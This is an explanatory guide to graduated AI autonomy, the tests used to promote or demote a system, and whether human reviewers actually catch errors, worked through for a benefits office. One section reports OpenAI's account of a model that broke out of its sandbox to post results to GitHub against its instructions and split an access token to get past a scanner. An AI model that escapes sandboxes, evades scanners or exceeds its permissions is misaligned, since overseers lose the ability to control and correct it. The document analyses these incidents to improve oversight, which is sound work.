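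| L0, sandbox | Draft outputs in isolation | Reviews every output before it takes effect | Decision support |
| L1, draft | Prepare outputs for execution | Approves each output before it has outside effects | Approval |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill alone, under continuous monitoring | Intervenes only in exceptional cases | Full autonomy |

To leave the observation state, a skill needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate. The software divides the outputs for one skill into windows of equal size and calculates, for each window *W*:

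ρ(W) = (1 ÷ |W|) × Σ c(x)

Here |W| is the number of outputs in the window, and c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct output *x* and 0 if not. If officers correct 2 of 100 grants, ρ is 2%. A skill moves up one state if it meets these conditions:

- **C1:** the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **C2:** the correction rate is no higher than a fixed threshold.
- **Q1:** if the organisation has a validated program for scoring quality, a set share of the outputs reach a minimum score.
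- **Authorisation:** a person has explicitly approved the promotion, and the software has recorded it.

Suppose officers correct 9, 6, 4 and 2 grants in four successive windows of 100, and the threshold is 3%. The latest rate, 2%, is below both the threshold and the first window's 9%. With no scoring program, the skill now qualifies for promotion, but it stays at its current level until someone such as the head of benefits authorises the change.

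The software lowers a skill's state without anyone's approval if the correction rate passes another threshold or if new cases look too unfamiliar. To regain the higher state, the skill has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion makes sense for grants, because a mistaken promotion can leave a family without money for rent, whereas the main harm from a mistaken demotion is extra work for officers.

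Under C1, a system with no corrections in any window can never qualify, because zero isn't lower than zero. A system with a steady 2% rate passes or fails by chance. After a demotion, a system meets C1 almost automatically, since any ordinary window is better than the bad one that caused the demotion. The office could probably drop C1 and rely on C2.

The formula also counts rewording a greeting and fixing a wrong payment as one correction each. For grants, the office should count only corrections that change the amount, the date or the recipient.

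A more serious problem appears at L2, where people intervene only in exceptional cases. The correction rate may fall after a promotion because fewer people are looking. This makes the demotion trigger weakest when the system has the most authority, so the office has to keep checking a random sample of grants after it promotes the system. Weber and Taneja also recommend planting known errors, since a low correction rate may reflect inattentive reviewers.

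### What the pilot tested

Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, tested their software in a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per arm. One AI model wrote answers in the style of a particular professional, and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as giving a realistic next step. The answers averaged 0.717 when the first model could only look up passages from the professional's material, and 0.957 when the software had turned that material into guidance on method and style.

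In the other arm, the average fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, then returned to 0.957 after the software switched to a method that combines several candidate answers. The score for giving a realistic next step fell much further, to 0.770, and recovered only to 0.905. An organisation that demotes an AI system on a quality score should therefore set a threshold for each quality as well as for the average.

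The pilot tested whether software can detect and repair a loss of quality. It did not test whether promotion is safe, since the paper reports no skill moving from one state to another. A model produced the scores before any person had validated the answers, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. The framework also gives no values for the correction thresholds or the window size, so an office that adopts it has to set these itself.

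### Formal upgrades in finance

A scheme from September 2026 makes promotion more formal. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), who work at the bank Santander's AI lab, propose an architecture called ARIA for financial firms that use many AI agents. It has five levels:

| Level | How the agent works |
| --- | --- |
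| L0, supervised | A person reviews every output before anything happens |
| L1, assisted | The agent proposes, and a person approves within a set time |
| L2, monitored | The agent acts within tight limits under real-time monitoring |
| L3, delegated | The agent acts within broad limits, with periodic audits |
| L4, autonomous | People audit afterwards and review exceptions |

Good results can support an upgrade, but a person must approve it in writing, based on stress tests or deliberate attempts to make the agent fail. Where the stakes are significant, independent validators must check the evidence. The firm also needs a way to reverse the upgrade. The new authority has a time limit, after which the firm must recertify the agent.

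The time limit improves on the Digital Apprentice, where a promoted skill keeps its state until a trigger fires. If the monitoring fails unnoticed, that skill could stay at L2 for years. Under ARIA, someone would at least have to look at it when the certificate expired.

Demotion can be immediate. The firm can contain an agent in steps, by monitoring it more closely, reducing its authority, confining it to an isolated environment or shutting it down. One trigger is "boundary pressure", when an agent keeps coming close to its limits without breaking them. If the number of grants between 950 and 1,000 euros doubled after the benefit office set its 1,000-euro limit, someone should find out why.

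ARIA also monitors the combined results of many agents. In one simulation, 200 credit agents each passed their own fairness check on every decision. But the gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, because the agents had less precise information about one group and became more cautious about uncertainty over time. When the software reduced some agents' authority and applied corrections each time the gap passed 5 points, the gap stayed at about 5.2 points.

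That software had immediate access to the exact gap, which a bank wouldn't have. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and don't claim that the architecture works in production or that Santander uses it. The general point still applies to the benefit office, where checks of individual grants can't reveal that households with irregular work wait three weeks while others wait two days. The evidence for a promotion should therefore include waiting times by group.

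### Promotion in practice

Microsoft's Azure cloud service uses a similar scheme for AI agents that repair network faults, which Malik (2026) describes in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. An agent moves up a level if it meets set thresholds for a minimum period on several measures, including how often it succeeds, how often people override it and how often the software has to undo its work. If it fails too often on one kind of fault, it loses authority for that kind only. If failures rise overall, the whole system can return to only giving advice.

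Malik describes both promotion and demotion as automatic, unlike the other two schemes. This is easier to defend for network repairs than for benefit grants, because the design requires every action to be reversible and the software can quickly test whether a repair worked, while a benefit office may not learn for months that a grant was wrong. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults alone and make unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, none of which customers noticed. These are the company's own figures, and it hasn't published the thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

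A more public example is in Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. The pilot has three phases. In Phase 1, a licensed clinician must authorise every renewal. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in Phase 1.

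The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system has two chances to pass under the 97% measure, although some first reviewers may have been too cautious. A scheme should specify which figure counts before anyone sees the results, particularly when the reviewers work for the company that wants the system's level raised, as they did here. Utah's AI office has since started an independent review.

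The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the system. The contract lasts 12 months, with one possible extension, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. After about three months, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An organisation can avoid some of this conflict by deciding in advance who can demand a lower level of autonomy and who can authorise a higher one.

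### How many cases are enough

Suppose the benefit office will let the system pay a type of grant alone once it is 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Checking 100 grants isn't enough, even if all are correct, because a system with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 cases without a mistake. The office needs a sample so large that this would happen at most 5% of the time:

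0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore has to check 299 grants and find no errors. This assumes that officers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, a system with a 1% error rate appears to have a rate of 0.6%. The office then has to replace 0.99 with 0.994, and needs 498 grants. Stricter targets take far more work:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases if officers catch every error | Cases if they catch 60% |
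| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 49,928 |

At 12 minutes per grant, 299 checks take about 60 hours. The 29,956 checks would take nearly 6,000 hours, or four months of full-time work for all ten officers. Even if physicians had found no errors with Utah's first 250 patients, they could have shown only that the error rate was below about 1.2%.

A rule that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. The office could allow one error if it checked 473 cases, but the same system would still pass only about 32% of the time. To promote good systems reliably, the office needs a larger sample or a less demanding target.

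The office also has to fix the sample in advance. If officers check every grant and promote the system as soon as they see any 299 correct ones in a row, a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would be promoted after about 1,900 grants on average, or less than seven working days at this office. Repeating a failed test has a similar effect. The same system has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. After a failure, the office should require an explanation and a correction before allowing another attempt.

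The calculation also treats the cases as independent. If 200 of the 299 grants involve the same employer and the same payslip layout, officers have in effect checked one payslip many times. A random sample from several months would be better.

### When to demote

After the promotion, officers check a random 100 grants a month, and the office demotes the system if they find three or more errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% will have no errors in 36.6% of these samples, one in 37.0% and two in 18.5%. In the remaining 8% or so, the rule demotes a system that is no worse than before. The chance of at least one such demotion over 12 months is about 63%.

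Waiting for a fourth error would reduce these false alarms, but the office would also miss more real problems:

| True error rate | Chance of demotion at three errors in 100 | Chance of demotion at four errors in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 3% | 58% | 35% |
| 5% | 88% | 74% |

If officers catch only 60% of errors, a system with a 5% error rate looks like one with a 3% rate. The three-error rule then has a 58% chance of demoting it instead of 88%. The office could keep the rule and make the response proportionate, as ARIA does. After three errors, the affected grants would need approval again while officers check another 100, and the office would then decide whether the demotion should last. A payment to the wrong account should stop the system at once, without waiting for two more errors.

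Officers should look for the cause before they blame the system. Weber and Taneja point out that people's methods or the criteria may have changed instead. If a new rule on counting bonuses takes effect on April 1, officers will correct many grants that would have been right under the old rule. The system still has to lose authority until someone updates it, but its earlier record on other parts of the calculation may remain useful.

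Demotion also creates work. The office has about 4,800 grants a month with matching records, and returning all of them to approval would take 960 hours that officers don't have. This gives a manager a strong reason to explain away the three errors, which is a good argument for an automatic trigger. But the office also needs a plan for the extra work, such as hiring temporary staff or demoting only the affected type of claim.

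Some payments may already be waiting to go out when the level changes. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests numbering each version of an agent's authority. If the payment program authorised a grant under version 41 and a demotion then created version 42, the program would reject the old authorisation and evaluate the grant again. Shajari tested this with a trading agent and a simulated broker, which provides evidence that the mechanism can work but does not show that it prevents harm in practice.

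### OpenAI's pause and partial return

In 2026, OpenAI applied a binary control, then graduated ones, to one of its own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20 that year, describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. A small number of monitored uses revealed behaviour that the company's tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission to GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, a scanner detected an access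 token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two and reassembled it later so that the scanner wouldn't detect it.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause it and alert the user. The company then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

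This is better evidence than a promise to be careful, because OpenAI tested the safeguards against real failures before it restored access. But it designed its new tests from observed failures, so success on a replay shows little about failures nobody has seen yet. The model also doesn't always repeat its behaviour, so some replays may have gone well by chance. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it caused no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI doesn't say how many actions were caught or missed, or what evidence would justify wider access.

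OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it paused a major training run over cybersecurity risks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each workload before it could resume. Many stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. The benefit office could restart similarly after a serious error, by returning one type of grant at a time to its previous level.

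### What a good record leaves out

Good results on easy cases are weak evidence about hard ones. If the office checks 299 grants at random, about 60 will have conflicting records. If the system handles all 60 correctly, the office can conclude only that the error rate for such grants is below about 4.9%, so it needs a separate sample of them before it raises the level of autonomy for them.

Rare, serious errors are harder to rule out. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must test light driverless vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for commercial use. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles in each phase. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle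 Regulations* (2026) dates these rules to April 28, 2026. But 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that crashes happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. Fatal crashes are many millions of miles apart even for ordinary drivers, so the test miles provide almost no evidence about them. The state also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, which can cover dangers that test miles don't.

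For harms like these, the benefit office has to rely on hard limits. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, build such a limit into the permission itself. When a user first gives an agent authority, the user also fixes a ceiling *B*. Whatever authority the software later proposes on the basis of good results, the agent gets only the part that lies within the ceiling:

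active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

If the ceiling for a single grant is 2,000 euros and someone proposes 2,500 after a good year, the system gets 2,000. Only the user can raise the ceiling, by explicitly authorizing a higher one. Zhang and Zhang are especially wary of evidence that the agent produces itself, such as tests it ran or logs it wrote, because the agent would be helping to justify an increase in its own authority.

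*The system may behave differently when someone is checking.* OpenAI accepts that test conditions never fully match real use, and a capable model may recognise a test. At the approval level, an officer looks at every grant, so a clean record there doesn't prove that the system will do equally well alone. The office can reduce this risk by choosing which payments to check only after the system has made them. Claimants may change their behaviour too. Once they learn that the system pays grants below 1,000 euros without review, a few dishonest ones will claim just under that amount, and no record from before the promotion can include those claims.

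When a model is updated, its old record may no longer count. Zhang and Zhang would have the user list in advance which kinds of change leave a permission in force. Any other change suspends the permission, even if it doesn't let the agent do anything new. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, instead calls for repeating earlier tests and automatically demoting the agent if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. Evidence can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets, which should lose authority when markets become turbulent.

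The benefit office could repeat its test on 500 old grants for each new version. This would catch many new mistakes, but not those on kinds of claims missing from the old grants. So it is safer to return simple grants to the approval level until officers have checked 299 new ones. The office receives that many in under two working days, and the checks take about 60 hours, or 4% of the team's monthly time.

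A task that comes up 20 times a month would take 15 months to reach 299 cases, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. The system's record alone can't justify full autonomy for such a task, so an officer should keep approving each case.

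## Checking that people still exercise control

Every level short of full autonomy depends on a person who reads, decides, approves or objects. Still requiring an officer to approve a rare kind of case, for example, helps only if she notices when the system is wrong. A recorded approval doesn't show whether she understood the case, so the office has to test that separately. Research going back to the 1980s suggests that the office shouldn't assume the results will be good.

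### The jobs that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants where a computer runs the process. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to monitor the computer and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer do it, the experienced operator may be no better than the beginner. She also has almost no information about the plant's current state when she answers a sudden alarm, whereas operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. The alarm probably means something unusual has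 happened, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work.

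In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was supervising the car.

Unlike a plant operator, a benefits officer works on a case that doesn't change while she reads it. She can compare a draft refusal with the documents, so her task isn't impossible in Bainbridge's sense. But she can get out of practice as easily as an operator can. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Similarly, an officer who joins after the system is introduced may never have worked out an entitlement herself.

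Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator. The office could have each officer decide one claim a day from the documents alone, with the system's draft hidden. At half an hour per claim, this would take ten officers a total of 100 hours a month. The office could also compare these independent decisions with the system's.

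### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means not monitoring a system closely enough because it usually works. Automation bias means following its output without enough checking. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained them together in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, as when an officer checks refusals while answering claimants' calls. Telling her to concentrate harder probably won't help much, because she still has to answer the calls.

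The kind of mistake matters too. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied how people respond when a reliable decision aid fails for the first time. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. In the benefit office, a draft that counts a bonus twice is wrong advice, and the officer can catch it by checking the figures in front of her. If the draft leaves out a document, she has to look for something that isn't on the screen.

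Experience offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and radiologists at every level of experience were susceptible. Explanations can make people's decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning model. They chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. The office therefore can't assume that a clear summary of the system's reasons will help officers find its mistakes.

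### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers call one version of this problem the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while the system works but makes it worse when the system fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this claim, for which their main evidence is a meta-analysis from 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

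The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance generally improved with more automation during routine work (an average of 0.51), but worsened when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34). People's understanding of the situation, measured partly by whether they followed wrong advice, also got worse with more automation (−0.29).

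The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also chose or carried out an action. The averages in these experiments were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. For the benefit office, this suggests that the risk rises most when the system moves from collecting documents to proposing refusals. However, only nine of the 18 experiments tested people after a breakdown, so the −0.90 probably comes from very few experiments. The method also used ranks based on statistical significance, which can't show how large an effect is. Most of the participants were students.

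Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation and didn't cause the expected harm to their handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

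Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test. The automation in the simulator guided operators through procedures, and it never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, so there was little reason to expect the automation to make it harder to handle. The experiment had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition. It measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew their current values. The operators' own ratings did show the trend that the lumberjack effect predicts.

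In a separate reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can safely predict how people will perform in complex systems from experiments on simple ones. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is open for real workplaces. The work of an officer with one draft on her screen is probably closer to the simple experiments than to running a reactor, but like the reactor crew, she is a trained professional. An office can answer the question for its own staff much more easily than researchers can answer it in general.

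### Rules that count on a capable reviewer

Governments often require human review without checking whether people can do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 such policies, and the version published a year later covers 41. Green found that the policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies require. He also thinks such policies help agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility when an algorithm does harm.

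Green's survey covers what policies assume, so it can't show how well any particular office reviews its decisions. But the assumption is still common. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as "quickly becoming the default answer" in American rules for AI in government.

### Control during operation and oversight afterwards

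In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control consists of practical measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight is mainly review afterwards, along with decisions about policy and governance. For example, an officer who checks a draft refusal before it goes out exercises control, while an auditor who reads a sample of last month's refusals carries out oversight.

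The boundary isn't always clear. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active" oversight, in which a person watches the system live and can step in. In their example of a production line, managers can call the quality inspector either part of the system or someone who oversees it. The EDPS uses "human oversight" mainly for what people do while a system runs. A contract that promises "human oversight" should therefore specify whether the person acts before or after the decision takes effect.

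A person exercising control can save a family from a wrong refusal only if she has time to act and understands what she is looking at. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that change the code of complex software. Even the software's developers often can't foresee the effects of a change, so watching the model work achieves little, and automated tests are more useful. Review afterwards can repair a mistake only if someone can reverse it in time, as banks sometimes do with fraudulent transfers.

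Both depend on someone detecting the failure, and the records may not show it. If the benefit office learns about wrong refusals only from appeals, it will miss the ones that households didn't appeal, and the system will look more accurate than it is. The auditor should therefore draw a random sample of all refusals, including uncontested ones.

Manheim and Homewood think an organisation has to make a case that its supervision is good enough for the risk, since the presence of a human in the loop doesn't prove it. They provide a template for documenting each method. Filled in for refusals, it might look like this:

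| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Method | An officer decides each refusal after checking the system's draft |
| Timing and type | During operation; human control |
| Risk | An eligible household loses its benefit |
| What the person does | Reads the file, writes her own reason, and sends or rejects the refusal |
| Conditions | Enough time, every document, and freedom to reject the draft |
| How it can fail | Acceptance out of habit; documents missing from the draft; pasted reasons |
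| Review plan | 50 planted errors each quarter, and again after any change of model |

The row on failure is the most useful, because it tells the office what to test.

### Four conditions for a useful reviewer

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective human oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decision, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS wants organisations to create these conditions instead of leaving them to the reviewer.

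From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. On paper, advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. The way the system presented its results also made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

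In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had the power to stop wrong debt notices to welfare recipients. Many processed the notices without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded them for issuing more. More training wouldn't have fixed this, because staff were responding to how their managers measured their work.

A 2025 experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre suggests that reviewers' loyalties affect their decisions even without targets. In it, 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that feature, and some received none. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers in a benefit office whose managers talk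 only about the backlog might similarly put clearing it ahead of fairness, however good their software is.

### What an approval rate can show

The easiest figure to collect is how often people agree with the system, but it is also easy to misread. This is especially true for coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. As these requests pile up, people tend to answer them less carefully, which is called approval fatigue. A very high approval rate may result from this fatigue or from an agent that mostly asks to do harmless things, such as reading a file.

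Anthropic's records of Claude Code don't settle this either. Experienced users often let the agent act without asking, but they may do so because they would rather spend their time checking the finished code, not because they are tired of the requests. Comparing approval rates for different kinds of request is more informative. If people approve 99% of requests to read a file but 70% of requests to delete one, they are evidently paying some attention. If they approve 97% of both, they may not be reading the requests at all.

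For the benefit office's refusals, suppose 3% of the system's 3,000 monthly drafts are wrong and officers never reject a correct one:

| Officers who | Wrong drafts they reject | Share of drafts they accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find every error | 90 | 97.0% |
| Find 60% of errors | 54 | 98.2% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 100.0% |

The approval rates of perfect and useless reviewers differ by only three percentage points. Even a 97% approval rate is weak evidence that officers are catching errors, because officers who rejected 90 correct drafts at random would have the same rate.

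A month with no rejections deserves a quick response. An officer who handles 300 drafts a month and finds 60% of the errors should reject about five, and would reject none in only about 0.4% of months. If she rejects none, either her cases were unusually easy or she isn't reviewing them.

### Planting errors

A more direct test is to give officers drafts that the office knows are wrong. A tester takes closed claims on which two experienced officers agreed, updates the names and dates, puts one mistake into each draft, and mixes the drafts into ordinary work. Officers should know that these tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The mail program must hold the letter for every test case so that the test never harms a claimant.

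The tester should also include some correct drafts and count how many of them the officers reject. Otherwise, an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the office plants 50 errors and officers find 30. The catch rate is 60%, but with only 50 cases the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

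Here *p* is the measured rate (0.6), *n* is the number of planted errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives a range of about 46% to 72%. If 90 drafts a month are wrong, officers miss between 25 and 49 of them, with 36 as the best estimate. If the office had decided beforehand that officers must catch at least 80%, the review has clearly failed. A target of 70% falls inside the range, so the office would need more cases to tell whether officers met it. Planting 200 errors and getting the same 60% would narrow the range to between 53% and 67%.

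The average can hide the most important result. The 50 errors might break down like this:

| Planted error | Planted | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong arithmetic | 20 | 19 |
| A document contradicts the draft | 15 | 8 |
| The draft leaves out a document | 15 | 3 |

These officers check sums very well but almost never notice a missing document. The overall 60% catch rate applies to real work only if real errors come in the same proportions. If six in ten of the system's actual mistakes were missing documents, with the rest split equally between the other two kinds, officers would catch only about 42% of all its mistakes.

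Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This is a serious objection to a test with hundreds of planted errors, but planting 50 a quarter among 9,000 drafts would raise the share of wrong drafts only from 3% to about 3.5%. The office can also tell officers afterwards which mistakes the tester planted.

Two other limits are harder to remove. Officers who expect a test probably read more carefully, so the measured catch rate may be too high. Testers can also plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of, although checking a random sample of real decisions from scratch can catch some unanticipated mistakes.

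The office shouldn't use these results to rank its staff. With 50 errors spread across ten officers, each gets about five, and an officer who finds three of five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 88%.

### Time, workload and authority to refuse

Reviewing 3,000 refusals a month at ten minutes each takes 500 of the ten officers' 1,500 hours. This plan assumes that ten minutes is enough for each review. The office can check by timing experienced officers as they decide a few claims from the documents alone. If they need 25 minutes, an officer who spends ten can't be reading the whole file. She may be checking the summary instead, which is easier.

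The software's records show whether officers spend even the planned time. If they close each draft after four minutes on average, they are doing 200 hours of review instead of the planned 500. A long recorded time is weak evidence of careful review, since the claim may have been open on the screen while the officer was at lunch. Records of which documents an officer opened are more useful, as are comparisons between mornings and the end of the day.

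Green made the same point about workload in the *Financial Times*, saying that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, 2025). The EDPS describes content moderators who have only seconds to judge whether a flagged item is harmful.

An inspector can check officers' authority to reject drafts by tracing what happened after the last 20 rejections. She should find out how many a manager reversed, how long each rejection took compared with an acceptance, and whether it appeared in anyone's appraisal. If there were fewer than 20, the reason is also worth investigating. Officers should also be able to tell her in confidence whether anyone has discouraged them from rejecting drafts, because managers rarely put such advice in writing.

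### When a check fails

The right response depends on why officers missed the errors. In the test with planted errors, they overlooked 12 of the 15 missing documents, probably because the screen showed them only what the system had used. The office can redesign the review screen to list every document in the file and mark those the draft doesn't mention. It could also hide the draft until the officer has recorded her own view.

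It should then repeat the test with new errors. If officers now find 41 of 50, the catch rate is 82%, with a range of about 69% to 90%. If the redesign had made no difference, an improvement this large would occur less than 2% of the time.

If officers don't have enough time, a better screen won't be enough, and each officer will need fewer cases. At 20 minutes per refusal, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month. Reviewing the 1,200 grants with conflicting records takes another 240 hours, leaving 260 for other work. At 30 minutes per refusal, the total rises to 1,740 hours, and the office would need two more officers. It could also stop reviewing grants when the harm a review prevents doesn't justify the time it takes.

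The office can also move refusals to a lower level of autonomy. The system would still collect and sort documents but no longer draft the decision. The meta-analysis gives some support for this, since the problems were worst where systems moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Officers would have to work out each refusal themselves, which takes longer but keeps them in practice.

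If reviewers catch nothing, managers may want to save money by giving the system more autonomy instead. This may well be right for document requests, because little depends on the review. For refusals, the hard limit rules it out, and a failed review is no evidence that the system can work without review.

Sometimes the office should withdraw the system. The EDPS says human oversight can't make up for a system that isn't accurate enough. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. If trained officers with enough time and every document still can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one, a second reviewer with the same information is unlikely to help much.

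Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then get public, democratic approval. A small office may find the full procedure too slow, but it can at least run the planted-error test on a copy of the system before launch, when the system is still easy to withdraw.

A failed check also casts doubt on decisions the office has already made. If officers have been catching 60% of the errors, about 108 wrong refusals went out over the past three months. The office can't reread all 9,000 immediately, but its software can list the refusals where the file contained a document that the draft didn't mention. Officers should start with those and contact the households before the appeal deadline.
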